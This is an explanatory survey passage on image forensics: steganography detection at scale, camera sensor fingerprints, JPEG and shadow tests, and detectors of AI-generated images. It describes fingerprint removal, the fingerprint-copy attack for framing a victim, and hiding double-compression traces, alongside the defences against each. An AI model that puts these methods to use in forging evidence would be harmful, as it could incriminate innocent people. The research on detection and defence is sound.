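They next searched one million images from USENET, a network of online discussion groups. According to LinuxSecurity's *scanning usenet for steganography*, Stegdetect flagged about 20,000 of them, and the researchers tried 1.8 million words and phrases as passwords on the images flagged for JSteg and JPHide but again found no message.

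Arnold Reinhold objected that a failed password search proves little. Provos (2001) replied in *Stegdetect 0.4 released and results from USENET search available* that a lack of significant use was only one of several possible explanations. He contrasted this with a claim in the *New York Times* that about 0.6% of millions of pictures on auction and pornography sites held hidden messages. A detector with a false-alarm rate of 0.6% would flag the same share of pictures even if none held a message.

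The password search does provide some evidence. Provos and Honeyman cite a study in which nearly 25% of passwords could be guessed with a dictionary. If the same were true of people who hide messages, and the computers had tested genuine messages from 20 of them, the chance of guessing no passwords would have been about 0.3%. But people who hide messages may choose better passwords than most, and Stegdetect missed 15% to 60% of JPHide messages even in good photographs. The searches make widespread use of these programs unlikely, but they can't rule out rare use or better methods.

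The difficulty remains even with a much better detector. Suppose that ten images in a million carry a message, and a detector catches 90% of stego images at a false-alarm rate of 2%. It will flag nine of the ten stego images and about 20,000 innocent ones, so only one alarm in about 2,200 is genuine. In general,

share of alarms that are genuine = s × c / (s × c + (1 − s) × f)

where s is the share of images that carry a message, c is the catch rate and f is the false-alarm rate.

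A detector that caught every hidden message would find only one more. For half of the alarms to be genuine, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 110,000. The reverse JPEG compatibility attack, retrained on Flickr photographs, flagged one innocent image in 10,000. Even at that rate, a search of a million images would produce about 100 false alarms and nine genuine ones.

It is also hard to show that a false-alarm rate is low enough. If a detector makes no mistakes on 1,500 innocent images, its user can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 0.2%. To show that the rate is below one in 110,000, the user would need to test about 330,000 innocent images without a false alarm, all from the source the detector will monitor.

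A platform can avoid this problem by altering every picture instead of trying to detect the ones that hide something. Sun and colleagues used DeepMIH to hide pictures in ten images, then uploaded the images to X, Instagram and Facebook. X and Instagram left the hidden pictures intact, but Facebook's compression made them unrecoverable. After the researchers trained DeepMIH on simulated Facebook compression, it could recover degraded copies. A platform that varied its compression at random would be harder to prepare for.

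### Looking for a sender instead of an image

Willie can also improve his chances by combining the evidence from all of a sender's images, as the square root law implies. Suppose a hidden message raises a detector's score by an average of 0.3 standard deviations. Willie's detection error is then 44% if he tests one image, but about 7% if he averages the scores of 100 independent images.

Pooling makes mismatch worse if Willie compares everyone with the same laboratory standard. An innocent person's phone might also raise every score by 0.3 standard deviations, so 100 of their pictures would look as suspicious as Alice's. Pevny and Ker instead compared the senders with each other. Their method needs neither training examples nor knowledge of how Alice hides her messages.

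The method first reduces each image to 274 features that are sensitive to hidden data but not to the picture's subject. It then measures the distance between each pair of senders by comparing the features of all their images. Finally, it checks whether each sender is unusually far from the senders most like them. For example, if a sender is 6 units from their nearest neighbours, and those neighbours are typically 2 units from theirs, the sender's outlier score is about 3. A score near 1 is normal. Because the method compares each sender only with similar senders, it allows for some groups of users having more varied cameras than others.

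Pevny and Ker tested this approach on more than a million images from real social networks. A larger set of 7,850 features, which detects short messages better when training examples are available, at first did worse. Irrelevant variations added up across thousands of features, and without examples the method had no way to separate them from the useful variation. They then used laboratory images to find combinations of features that respond strongly to hidden data but vary little among innocent pictures. With these combinations, the method could identify a guilty sender almost uniquely, even when the laboratory images were made with a different hiding method than the sender's.

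Searches on this scale also need fast software. One of the most sensitive feature sets took about 25 minutes to compute for a one-megapixel image. At that rate, a million such images would take one machine roughly 48 years. Pevny and Ker's version for graphics processors took 2.6 seconds per image, which would cut the total to 30 days.

A ranking replaces thousands of alarms with a short list of people to investigate, but somebody will be at the top even if everyone is innocent. An unusual camera or editing program can put an innocent person there, so Willie still needs other evidence before he acts. The method also assumes that most senders are innocent and that Willie knows which images came from the same person. Alice can make her images harder to link by spreading them over several accounts.

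## Which traces of cameras and editing can investigators still rely on?

Camera noise makes steganalysis harder but helps image forensics, because part of it is the same in every photograph a camera takes. Before AI-generated images became common, investigators relied on this pattern and on traces of editing, such as signs of repeated compression or shadows that point the wrong way. Forgers found ways to attack most of these traces, but ordinary changes in phones and websites reduced their usefulness at least as much.

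### The fingerprint of a sensor

No two pixels of a camera sensor respond to light in exactly the same way, because the silicon is never perfectly uniform. A pixel that is 1% too sensitive records 101 where it should record 100, and 202 where it should record 200. The pattern of these small errors across the sensor is its photo-response non-uniformity (PRNU), or sensor fingerprint. Kirchner (2022), in *Sensor Fingerprints*, gives the usual model:

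photograph = scene + scene × K + other noise

The fingerprint, K, has one small number for each pixel, such as 0.01 for the pixel above. The other noise differs from one photograph to the next.

To estimate K, an examiner takes several photographs with the suspect's camera, ideally of an evenly lit blank surface. A filter removes the noise from each one, and the examiner subtracts the result from the photograph to get a residual W. If I is the recorded brightness, the estimate for each pixel is

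K̂ = (W₁I₁ + W₂I₂ + … ) / (I₁² + I₂² + … )

Suppose a pixel has brightnesses of 100, 150 and 200 in three photographs, and residuals of 3, −1 and 4. The estimate is 950 / 72,500, or about 0.013. Bright photographs count for more because the fingerprint is stronger in them. The random noise averages out as the examiner adds photographs.

The examiner then extracts the residual of the disputed photograph and correlates it with the fingerprint multiplied by that photograph. In a 12-million-pixel image, two unrelated noise patterns typically have a correlation of about 0.0003 by chance. A correlation of 0.01 would therefore be strong evidence of a match, although it is close to zero.

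Most examiners convert the correlation into a score called the peak-to-correlation energy (PCE). A program slides the fingerprint across the photograph and calculates the correlation at every position:

PCE = (highest correlation)² / (average squared correlation at other positions)

If the photograph came from that camera, the correlation has a sharp peak where the pixels line up. A peak of 0.01 against typical values of 0.0003 gives a peak-to-correlation energy (PCE) of about 1,100, well above the usual match threshold of 60.

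That threshold comes from *Large Scale Test of Sensor Fingerprint Camera Identification* (Goljan, Fridrich and Filler, 2009), which tested more than a million Flickr images from 6,896 cameras of 150 models. According to Kirchner, the test matched 97.6% of photographs to the right camera, with a false-alarm rate of 0.0024%, or about one in 42,000.

This rate is very low, but much higher than chance would produce. If the correlations followed a bell curve, a PCE above 60 at a given position would occur about once in 100 trillion comparisons. Most of the false matches must have had another cause, such as software shared by two cameras or mistakes about which camera took a picture.

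Checking one suspect's camera is unlikely to produce a false match, but searching a million camera fingerprints would produce about 24. Klier and Baier, in *Source Camera Identification* (2025), therefore distinguish between verifying a suspected camera, which can produce court evidence, and searching a collection, which can only produce leads.

Investigators wanted camera fingerprinting mainly for child sexual abuse cases. Defendants in these cases often said the pictures had come from someone else's camera, as Jessica Fridrich explained in *Research links digital images, cameras* (Barker, 2006). The article compares the fingerprint to the scratches a gun leaves on a bullet. *A leak in PRNU based source identification. Questioning fingerprint uniqueness* (Iuliani, Fontani and Piva, 2020) cites *United States v. Railey* (2011), a federal case in Alabama, as an example of the method's use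 in court. The Netherlands Forensic Institute and Amped Software supply police with programs that match pictures to cameras.

The fingerprint can also reveal edits. In *Detecting Digital Image Forgeries Using Sensor Pattern Noise*, Lukáš, Fridrich and Goljan (2006) looked for regions where the camera's fingerprint was missing, because pasted material doesn't carry it at the right position. This works less well for small areas. In a square of 128 by 128 pixels, chance alone typically produces a correlation of 0.008, so a true correlation of 0.02 would barely stand out, though it would be unmistakable across a whole photograph.

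### Removing a fingerprint and stealing one

A whistleblower or anyone else who wants to stay anonymous can try to remove the fingerprint. Slight blurring or compression is rarely enough, because the evidence is spread over millions of pixels. A more effective method replaces each small patch of a picture with a similar-looking patch from elsewhere in it, so the pixels no longer line up with the fingerprint. In an example from Kirchner, this reduced the PCE from 5,617 to 32 and typically changed a pixel by about 3 brightness levels out of 255. An examiner who has several pictures altered this way can combine them to partly restore the link to the camera.

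One removal method trained a neural network to lower the detector's score while keeping the picture looking good. Like OutGuess, it protected against the test its designers had in mind. It worked well if the examiner used the same noise filter as the network, but much less well if the examiner used a different one.

A forger can also frame an innocent person. In this fingerprint-copy attack, the forger collects photographs that the victim has published, estimates the fingerprint from them and adds it to a picture from another camera:

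forged picture = picture × (1 + αK̂)

The forger chooses α so that the fingerprint is strong enough to match but not suspiciously strong. Kirchner considers it practically impossible to stop a competent forger from getting a high score this way, so a match alone can't prove that a picture is genuine.

Goljan, Fridrich and Chen, in *Sensor Noise Camera Identification* (2010), found that the victim can often expose the theft of a camera's fingerprint. Their triangle test relies on the random noise and picture content that the forger's estimate of the fingerprint picks up from every stolen photograph. If the forger used 20 photographs, each contributed roughly a twentieth of the estimate, and traces of all 20 end up in the forgery.

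The victim takes new photographs, which the forger can't have used, and makes a clean fingerprint from them. The victim then compares the forgery with an old photograph that the forger may have stolen. If the two have only the fingerprint in common, their residuals should have a correlation of about

(old photograph with fingerprint) × (forgery with fingerprint) × μ / q²

where the first two terms are correlations, μ corrects for the contents of the two pictures, and q measures the quality of the clean fingerprint. Ignoring the corrections, two correlations of 0.1 predict a correlation of 0.01 between the pictures. If it is actually 0.03, they share something else, and the forger probably used the old photograph. The victim uses photographs that the forger never had to find out how far the prediction normally errs.

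Goljan and colleagues planted the fingerprint of one Canon camera in six Flickr pictures from another. They calibrated a test for stolen photographs on 669 innocent ones and measured what share of the stolen ones it identified at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%.

| Photographs the forger used | Stolen photographs identified |
|---|---|
| 20 | 100% |
| 50 | 60–100% |
| 100 | 20–76% |

The lowest figures came from a picture in which an overexposed sky filled more than a quarter of the frame. For one forgery made from 100 photographs, testing a single stolen photograph exposed the forgery about 48% of the time, but pooling the evidence from 40 old photographs, about half of them stolen, exposed it 99% of the time.

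The test requires the victim to have some of the stolen photographs. A forger who borrows the camera, takes new pictures and deletes them leaves the victim nothing to compare. But if the same forger makes two forgeries, the victim can compare them with each other because both contain the same flawed copy of the fingerprint. This comparison exposed 82% to 99% of forgeries when the copy came from 20 photographs, and 40% to 85% when it came from 100.

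A victim who has published 10,000 photographs may have to test all of them. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the test would wrongly flag about ten as stolen even if the disputed picture were genuine, so a few alarms are weak evidence that the picture is forged.

Forgers later learned to remove more of the picture content from their estimates of the fingerprint, which can defeat the triangle test. Kirchner describes the contest as a game of cat and mouse, but reports one defence that forgers had no known practical way to defeat in 2022. JPEG compression removes mostly fine detail, including the finest part of the fingerprint. If the victim has published only JPEGs compressed to about quality 85, a forger can't recover that part, and an examiner will find it missing from a supposedly uncompressed forgery. The unpublished detail works like a secret key, because a forger who knows exactly how the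 test works still can't pass it without that detail. The defence doesn't help if the disputed picture is itself a JPEG, as most are.

### What a second JPEG save leaves behind

An editor who opens a JPEG file, changes it and saves it again usually makes the software round the coefficients twice. Suppose the first step size for one type of coefficient was 5 and the second is 3. After the first save, every coefficient is a multiple of 5, and the second save divides it by 3 and rounds again:

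| After the first save | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divided by 3 | 0 | 1.67 | 3.33 | 5 | 6.67 | 8.33 | 10 |
| Stored value | 0 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 10 |

No coefficient ends up as 1, 4, 6 or 9, and the same gaps recur every five values. A photograph saved only once has no such gaps. In real files, the software also rounds the pixels between the two saves, which moves a few coefficients into the gaps but doesn't fill them.

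If the first step is smaller than the second, the pattern is different. With steps of 2 and then 3, the values 2 and 4 both become 1, only 6 becomes 2, and 8 and 10 both become 3, so the histogram alternates between high and low bars. Two saves with the same step size leave no such pattern because the second rounding changes almost nothing.

The spacing of the gaps also helps an examiner work out the first step size. Binghamton University lists papers on this problem from 2003 and 2008, and the 2008 papers are intended for use in steganalysis.

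People crop their pictures and websites recompress them, so a second save is not evidence of forgery. An examiner learns more if part of the picture lacks the gaps that a second save leaves. When a forger pastes an object into a JPEG photograph, the object's old grid of 8-by-8 blocks has only a one in 64 chance of lining up with the background's grid, so after the final save the background shows the gaps but the object usually doesn't.

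In 2011, Matthew Stamm and K. J. Ray Liu published a way to fill the gaps in the histogram. After the first save with a step of 5, a coefficient of 10 could originally have been anything from 7.5 to 12.5. Their method adds random noise to spread such coefficients over this range, along the smooth curve normal for uncompressed photographs. The forger can then save the picture again, and the histogram looks as though the picture had been compressed only once.

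The added noise was detectable. Giuseppe Valenzise, Marco Tagliasacchi and Stefano Tubaro recompressed suspect pictures at many quality settings and measured the roughness of each result. When they reached the original step size of 5, every value between 7.5 and 12.5 went back to 10. This removed the added noise and made the picture noticeably smoother, which revealed both that noise had been added and what the original setting was.

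Shiyue Lai and Rainer Böhme found another weakness in Stamm and Liu's method in 2011. Compression often rounds all the coefficients of a fine pattern to zero, so their original distribution can't be estimated. The method left these coefficients at zero, which is very unusual in an uncompressed photograph. Lai and Böhme repaired the method by filling in plausible values, then detected the repaired version with a comparison borrowed from steganalysis.

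These countermeasures defeated particular disguises in high-quality laboratory files. A website that resaves the picture with much larger quantization steps can erase both the gaps and the noise a forger added to fill them.

### Pixels that predict their neighbours

Most cameras measure only one colour at each pixel. A mosaic of filters lets green light through to half the pixels, red to a quarter and blue to a quarter, and software fills in the missing colours from neighbouring pixels. For example, if the four nearest green values are 100, 104, 98 and 102, simple software fills in their average, 101. Two thirds of the colour values in a photograph are therefore calculated, and they are easier to predict from their neighbours than the measured values are.

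In 2005, Alin Popescu and Hany Farid proposed using this regular alternation to detect edits. An examiner predicts each value from its neighbours and looks at the errors, which form a repeating pattern of small and large values. If the pattern breaks off around a face, somebody may have pasted or retouched the face.

Enlarging a picture creates similar correlations. If a program doubles the width of a row containing 10, 20 and 14, it might produce 10, 15, 20, 17 and 14, where every second value is the average of its neighbours. Enlarging by a different amount produces a different repeating pattern, so an examiner can often estimate how much somebody resized an object to fit a scene.

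A forger can recreate the traces of colour interpolation by keeping one colour value per pixel, as a camera would, and recalculating the others. Matthias Kirchner and Rainer Böhme showed in 2008 that a forger can also hide resizing by slightly varying the positions at which the program calculates new pixels and by applying a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood. The filter breaks up the regular pattern left by resizing, but it leaves its own trace. Because neighbourhoods overlap, adjacent pixels have exactly the same value unusually often. Binghamton University lists a 2010 paper by Kirchner and Fridrich on detecting median filtering.

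Social networks unintentionally weaken all these traces when they resize and compress photographs. Halving a photograph's width and height combines about four old pixels into each new one, mixing measured and calculated values, so the alternation between them largely disappears. JPEG compression then removes much of the fine detail that contained the remaining correlations and adds a pattern that repeats every eight pixels. Because nearly every shared photograph has gone through such steps, signs of resizing are also weak evidence of forgery.

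The sensor fingerprint survives moderate compression better because an examiner knows which pattern to look for. But it is harder to match in a smaller picture, which has fewer pixels to compare. Shrinking a picture from 12 million pixels to 1.2 million raises the typical chance correlation from 0.0003 to 0.0009. To line up the fingerprint, the examiner must also work out how the network resized and cropped the picture.

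### Shadows and reflections

Geometric traces last longer because they don't depend on exact pixel values. If a single small light source, such as the sun or a street lamp, casts the shadows in a scene, a straight line from any point on a shadow through the point on the object that cast it leads to the light. In a photograph, these lines must therefore meet at one point, which may lie outside the frame.

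In a hypothetical photograph of a street lit by one lamp at night, positions are measured from the bottom left corner. One post has its top at (20, 20) and the tip of its shadow at (0, 0). Another has its top at (100, 30) and its shadow's tip at (100, 0). Lines drawn from each shadow's tip through the top of its post meet at (100, 100), so the lamp must be there. If the tip of a person's shadow is at (50, 0), the top of their head could be at (70, 40), which is on the line from that tip to the lamp. It couldn't be at (50, 40), because the line from the shadow would then go straight up and miss the lamp.

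Eric Kee, James O'Brien and Hany Farid turned this rule into a practical test in 2013. An analyst often can't tell exactly which part of an object cast a given part of a shadow, so they mark a range of possible directions, which forms a wedge in the picture. A program then checks whether any point lies inside all the wedges. If none does, the shadows can't have come from one light source.

O'Brien and Farid published a related test for reflections in 2012. The lines connecting objects to their reflections in a flat mirror are parallel in the real scene, so in a photograph they must also meet at one point, unless they remain parallel. If the line for an inserted person misses that point, the person's reflection is wrong.

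Shrinking a photograph moves all these points in proportion, so the lines still meet. Compression blurs edges slightly, which widens the wedges but rarely changes the result. These tests therefore work on social network pictures that have lost most of their pixel traces.

The main weakness of shadow and reflection tests is that many photographs contain no clear shadows or mirrors. An analyst can also go wrong by assuming there is one lamp when there are several, or that a curved mirror is flat. A forger who knows the rule can draw the shadow correctly, and 3D graphics software does so automatically. An impossible shadow is therefore good evidence of a fake, but a correct one is only weak evidence that a photograph is genuine.

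### False matches between modern phones

Phone makers damaged camera identification more widely than forgers did, though they had no reason to defeat forensic tests. Their phones now merge several exposures, remove noise and blur backgrounds before saving a picture. Some of this processing moves pixels, which makes examiners miss true matches, and some adds the same pattern to photographs from different phones, which produces false matches.

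High dynamic range (HDR) photographs, which combine several exposures to show both bright and dark areas, are a common cause of missed fingerprint matches. The hand holding the phone moves slightly between exposures, so the phone shifts parts of each one to line them up. Vázquez-Padín, Pérez-González and Martín-Del-Río (2025), in *Diagonal Artifacts in Samsung Images*, found that two parts of one Samsung HDR photograph had shifted by three pixels in opposite directions. The camera's fingerprint can't line up with both parts at once, so the examiner has to test each part separately.

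False matches are more dangerous because they can incriminate an innocent person. Iuliani and colleagues tested more than 33,000 Flickr images from 45 phone models and 25 camera models. They compared each fingerprint with photographs other people took with the same model, and counted how often the PCE exceeded 60.

| Model and resolution | False matches |
|---|---|
| iPhone XS Max, 12 megapixels | 0% |
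| iPhone 11 Pro, 12 megapixels | 8.5% |
| Samsung Galaxy S10, 12 megapixels | 18.1% |
| Huawei Mate 20 Pro, 20 megapixels | 27.4% |
| Huawei Mate 20 Pro, 40 megapixels | 0% |
| Fujifilm X-T30, 26 megapixels | 99.2% |

The rate for the Galaxy S10 is about 7,500 times the rate in the 2009 test. Telling apart cameras of the same model is harder than telling apart cameras chosen at random, but a court may need to do so if the defendant owns a popular phone. A higher threshold wouldn't solve the problem, because false matches often scored well above the median true match.

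Some of these matches could be genuine, because Flickr users might own several accounts or share a phone. Iuliani and colleagues think this unlikely for the phones they examined closely, since the photographs came from distant places. Serial numbers in the Fujifilm files confirmed that the cameras were different.

Later research found the sources of several of the shared patterns. *Apple's Synthetic Defocus Noise Pattern* (Vázquez-Padín, Pérez-González and Pérez-Miguélez, 2025) describes a noise pattern that iPhones add to the artificially blurred background of portrait photographs. Excluding the affected areas from the comparison greatly reduced false matches. Butora and Bas found that Adobe software had added a common pattern to photographs from some conventional cameras when developing the raw files.

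The Samsung pattern is harder to avoid. Vázquez-Padín and colleagues found it throughout ordinary photographs from the international versions of the Galaxy S9, S9+, S10 and S10+, and it was strongest in smooth areas such as sky. Most comparisons between these phones gave a PCE above 60, even between different models. The American versions have different chips and don't share this pattern, so an examiner who has tested one version of a phone may be wrong about the other.

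Raw photographs, which bypass most of the phone's processing, contain no such pattern. A fingerprint made from raw photographs taken with one Galaxy S10 produced no false matches in the team's tests and detected 94% of that phone's ordinary photographs. But the examiner needs the original phone to take the raw photographs. Samsung's cheaper A53 to A56 models can't save raw files, and photographs from different phones of these models often reached a PCE above 10,000.

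Loison, Bammey and colleagues (2026), in *A New Hope for PRNU on Modern Smartphones?*, tested whether the sensor's own fingerprint survives underneath such patterns. They collected 40 photographs from each of 30 recent phones and compared only phones of the same model with the same software version. Their adjusted score subtracts what the phones have in common:

adjusted score = PCE for the suspect's phone − average PCE for the other phones

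The table shows how many true matches each score found when the team set its threshold to allow 5% false matches.

| Phone | Ordinary PCE | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|
| iPhone 17 Pro Max, iOS 26.1 | 11.2% | 93.8% |
| iPhone 17 Pro Max, iOS 26.2 | 13.8% | 90.0% |
| Google Pixel 10 Pro | 50.8% | 60.0% |
| Google Pixel 10 Pro XL | 52.5% | 77.5% |
| Samsung Galaxy S25 Ultra, one software version | 30.0% | 44.0% |

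For the ordinary PCE, these thresholds ranged from 213 to 2,652, far above the usual 60. The large improvement on the iPhones shows that the sensor's fingerprint is still present and that the shared pattern was hiding it.

Loison and colleagues don't consider the adjusted score ready for casework. A false-match rate of 5% is about 2,000 times the rate in the 2009 test, and the team couldn't reliably measure much lower rates because each group had at most six phones.

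The calculation also assumes that the phone that took the picture is among those compared. Suppose that phone scores 900 and three innocent phones score 800 each. Its adjusted score is 100, and each innocent phone gets −33 because the 900 raises the average it is compared with. If the examiner doesn't have the right phone, the innocent ones get about 0 instead, which is closer to the threshold, so the real false-match rate could be higher than the experiment suggests.

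### How durable is camera identification?

For conventional cameras, the method comes close to a durable win. The fingerprint is a physical property of the sensor and stays stable over time, so an examiner can still match an old photograph to the camera that took it. The large-scale test also measured a false-match rate low enough to be useful in court. But the test used photographs from ordinary Flickr users, who weren't trying to avoid identification or frame anybody.

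These traces are less reliable against opponents who know how they work. People can remove a camera's fingerprint from a picture with some loss of quality, and forgers can plant one in another picture. The triangle test makes planting riskier, but its success depends on which photographs the victim still has and how many the forger used. The examiner has a lasting advantage only where the forger can't get the necessary information, such as the fine detail that published JPEG files lack.

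The published evidence also lags behind the cameras people use. Klier and Baier reviewed 100 influential papers and found only ten that reported the error rates needed to judge how well the method verifies a suspected camera. The latest of these on still images dates from 2016, and the newest iPhone in any published test collection they found came out in 2018. They question whether the method still deserves its reputation as the gold standard.

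An examiner who matches a photograph to a recent phone therefore needs to show how that photograph scores against other phones of the same model and software version. If those phones also score above 60, the match may identify only the model. A low score doesn't rule out the suspect's phone, because HDR processing or deliberate removal could have hidden its fingerprint.

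## Have detectors of AI-generated images kept up with the generators?

A fully synthetic image never passed through a camera, so it has no sensor fingerprint. But the fingerprint is weak evidence either way, because editing or shrinking a genuine photograph can remove it, and a forger can add one to a fake. Detectors of AI-generated images therefore look for traces of the generator. They often recognise images from familiar generators with more than 95% accuracy, but in a 2026 test, specialised detectors missed most of the fakes that had circulated online.

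### Traces that generators leave

Most image generators build a picture from a small grid of numbers. A neural network doubles the grid's width and height several times, adding detail each time. The simplest way to double a row is to write each value twice, so 10, 20 and 14 become 10, 10, 20, 20, 14 and 14. Every other difference between neighbours is then zero. Later steps smooth this pattern but may not remove it completely. Enlarging part of a photograph leaves similar regular correlations between its pixels.

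Such repetition is easiest to see in an image's frequency spectrum, which shows how strongly the image contains patterns of each width and direction. Photographs have a smooth spectrum, in which fine patterns are weaker than coarse ones. A pattern that repeats every few pixels adds bright spots or lines. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Semantics and Fingerprints*, describe the spectrum of a synthetic image, on a logarithmic scale, as

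spectrum ≈ Φ + Δ

where Φ is the typical spectrum of a photograph and Δ is the fingerprint of the generator. ProGAN, an early generator, leaves vertical stripes, while Stable Diffusion 1.4 leaves isolated spots. The team compared eight pairs of generators and found that the fingerprints in each pair mostly occupied different parts of the spectrum. A detector that has learned to look for stripes can therefore miss the spots.

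Other detectors try to recreate the picture with a generator. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Low, High, and Semantic-Level Vision-Language Learning for AI-Generated Image Detection* that a generator can usually reproduce its own images more accurately than photographs, so a close copy suggests the picture is synthetic. This method is slow, and it works less well if the picture came from a different generator than the one the detector uses.

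Many recent detectors start from a large vision network already trained for other purposes, such as CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions, or DINOv2, which Meta trained on pictures alone. The network turns each image into a list of numbers that describe it, and researchers train a classifier on those lists. Because the network has already processed a huge variety of pictures, the detector depends less on the flaws of one generator. But Yao and colleagues point out that these detectors usually shrink the image first, often to 256 by 256 pixels. Shrinking a 1,024 by 1,024 image to that size merges every 16 pixels into one, which removes much of the fine detail that contains the generator's traces.

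### Easy to spot "for now"

The leading image generators of the late 2010s, generative adversarial networks (GANs), were trained against a detector. One network produced images, a second learned to distinguish them from photographs, and each improved in response to the other. GAN images still kept traces that the second network had missed and an outside detector could find, although in theory the training could continue until no detector could find a difference.

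In *CNN-generated images are surprisingly easy to spot... for now* (2020), Sheng-Yu Wang and colleagues trained a detector, now usually called CNNSpot, on 362,000 photographs and the same number of ProGAN images. They blurred and compressed some of these images at random so that the detector wouldn't depend on the most fragile traces. It recognised images from most of the other generators they tried, although its training data included no images from them.

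Results for video that year were less encouraging. In the Deepfake Detection Challenge, Facebook and its partners gave contestants more than 100,000 videos with swapped faces. The best entry classified about 83% of a public test set correctly. On videos the contestants had never seen, the winner was right only about 65% of the time.

Diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture in many small steps, soon replaced GANs and leave fainter frequency traces. Cao, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Detectors Fail*, retrained CNNSpot on images from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and measured its balanced accuracy, the average of the share of synthetic images it catches and the share of real ones it accepts. Guessing gives 50%. The detector scored 99.2% on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 99.0% on the nearly identical version 1.5, but 63.0% on the image generator Midjourney and 50.6% on ADM, another diffusion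 model.

### Tests with accidental clues

A detector can also score well on a benchmark, a standard collection of test images, by picking up differences that have nothing to do with AI. GenImage, a popular benchmark, contained over a million photographs in JPEG format and over a million synthetic images that had never gone through JPEG compression. A detector could do well on it by calling every image without JPEG's grid of 8-by-8 blocks synthetic, but it would miss synthetic images saved as JPEGs.

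In 2024, Grommelt and colleagues showed that detectors had learned this difference in compression, along with a difference in image size. Removing both clues from the training data raised the accuracy of two common networks on unfamiliar generators by more than 11 percentage points. Cao and colleagues now compress all of GenImage's synthetic images to JPEG quality 96 before testing.

Even without such clues, a benchmark may not resemble what people share. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* collected images, videos and audio that circulated online in 2024. Published detectors had an AUC 45% lower for images and 50% lower for video than on earlier benchmarks. A 45% drop from an AUC of 0.99 leaves 0.54, barely better than guessing. Commercial detectors and retrained ones did better, but not as well as human forensic analysts.

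A larger test two years later gave similar results. In *How well are open sourced AI-generated image detection models out-of-the-box*, Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested 16 detection methods on 2.6 million images from 291 generators, without retraining the detectors. The best was 75.0% accurate and the worst 37.5%.

Overall scores like these don't show why a detector failed, and the remedy depends on the cause. The detector may not have been trained on images from that generator, a website may have compressed the image, or somebody may have altered it to escape detection.

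### New generators

Scientific diagrams allow a clear test of how detectors perform when only the generator changes. For *SciFigDetect*, Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) collected about 73,000 figures from published papers and used two recent generators, Google's Nano Banana Pro and OpenAI's GPT-image-1.5, to produce about 151,000 synthetic versions. They trained nine detectors on images from one generator or both. The table shows the results for Effort, which performed best of the nine when trained on both.

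| Trained on | Nano Banana figures caught | GPT figures caught | Real figures accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana | 97.6% | 28.4% | 99.7% |
| GPT | 52.0% | 99.0% | 99.9% |
| Both | 92.6% | 95.8% | 98.3% |

Effort classified almost all real figures correctly in every case, but it also classified many synthetic figures from the unfamiliar generator as real. It made this mistake on 72% of the GPT figures after training on Nano Banana, and on 48% of the Nano Banana figures after training on GPT. Its false-alarm rate alone would not reveal this problem.

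After training on Nano Banana alone, NPR, a detector that looks at relations between neighbouring pixels, caught 87.7% of the GPT figures but wrongly flagged about a third of the real ones. Retraining on figures from both generators raised its average accuracy to 94.0%. Another detector, PatchFor, still caught only 11.6% of the Nano Banana figures after training on both.

Even a small change to the generator can make detectors much less accurate. Cao and colleagues tested detectors on images from Stable Diffusion 1.5 and from Realistic Vision, a version of it trained further to make more photographic pictures. They kept the text prompts, random seeds and other settings the same. Most detectors that did well on the original did much worse on the modified version.

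Retraining on recent generators can restore much of the loss. In *OPENFAKE*, Livernoche, Arodi and colleagues (2025) reject the view that automatic detection is futile. They collected 963,000 synthetic images from 18 generators and three million real ones, and used them to train an ordinary neural network. It reached an F1 score of 0.99 on their test images and 0.86 on images from social media around the 2025 Canadian election. When trained on GenImage instead, the same network scored only 0.08 on the social media images, so almost all the improvement came from better training data.

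The social media result may be too favourable. The researchers identified the 163 fakes by examining more than 2,000 posted images themselves. Any fake that fooled them would have been excluded, so the test probably left out some of the hardest cases.

To keep the collection current, Livernoche and colleagues set up a public platform where people try to make images that fool the latest detector, and successful attempts become new training examples. This shortens the delay before detectors are trained on a new generator's images, but someone still has to obtain those images first, just as someone has to obtain examples of a new method of hiding messages.

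Cao and colleagues tried to avoid this delay by getting more varied examples out of one old generator. Their method, PROBE, adjusts the generator so that its images fool the current detector. For each image, the adjustment tries to minimise

loss = −log(1 − p) + λ × change

where p is the detector's estimate of the probability that the image is synthetic, "change" measures how much the picture's appearance has changed, and λ sets how much that matters. With natural logarithms, the first term is 4.6 when the detector is 99% sure that the image is synthetic and only 0.1 when it is 10% sure. The second term stops the generator from winning by producing nonsense. The researchers then add these difficult images to the detector's training set.

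PROBE, using DINOv2 as the detector and Stable Diffusion 2.1, a generator from 2022, averaged 93.9% balanced accuracy on seven benchmarks, four of which used images from social media and art websites. It also averaged 93.8% on a set of GANs and one generator of a third type, though it had trained on neither. These are among the best results for detecting images from unfamiliar generators. But it scored only 66.8% on FLUX, a newer generator, compared with at least 97.5% on each of the five other generators in the same collection. An average over many generators can hide one whose images the detector mostly misses, and a forger could use that one.

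Yao and colleagues' detector examines small patches of an image at full size, as well as a shrunken copy of the whole image. On ten unfamiliar generators, its lowest accuracy was 85.33%, compared with 70.33% for earlier methods.

### Ordinary compression

Websites that resize and compress pictures weaken the traces left by generators, just as they weaken the traces left by editing. In Hu and colleagues' tests, very light JPEG compression, at quality 95, reduced Effort's average accuracy from 95.6% to 71.6%. That is only about five points better than a detector that called every figure synthetic, which would score 66.7% because the average gives equal weight to real figures, GPT figures and Nano Banana figures. Adding random noise instead reduced Effort's score to 66.8% or slightly less, about the same as that baseline.

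Hu and colleagues had trained these detectors only on clean images. Compression is an easier problem than an unfamiliar generator, because developers know roughly how websites process images and can process their own training images the same way. PROBE's balanced accuracy stayed above 90% after strong blurring, JPEG compression at quality 65, or shrinking to half the width and height. Failure on compressed images is therefore often a sign of incomplete training, though stronger processing will eventually remove any trace that depends on fine detail.

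### Fakes that people have used as evidence

Most benchmarks still collect synthetic images directly from generators or from people who openly publish AI art. For *WildAIGC-Bench*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead searched news outlets, fact-checking websites and social media posts for individual fakes. They accepted an image only if they had specific evidence about it, such as the creator's admission, the original photograph or a published investigation. The collection has 600 AI-generated or AI-edited images and 638 photographs of similar subjects.

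All ten visual detectors did worse on this collection than they had on average across eight older benchmarks. The table shows three of the detectors and two general-purpose AI models that can answer questions about pictures.

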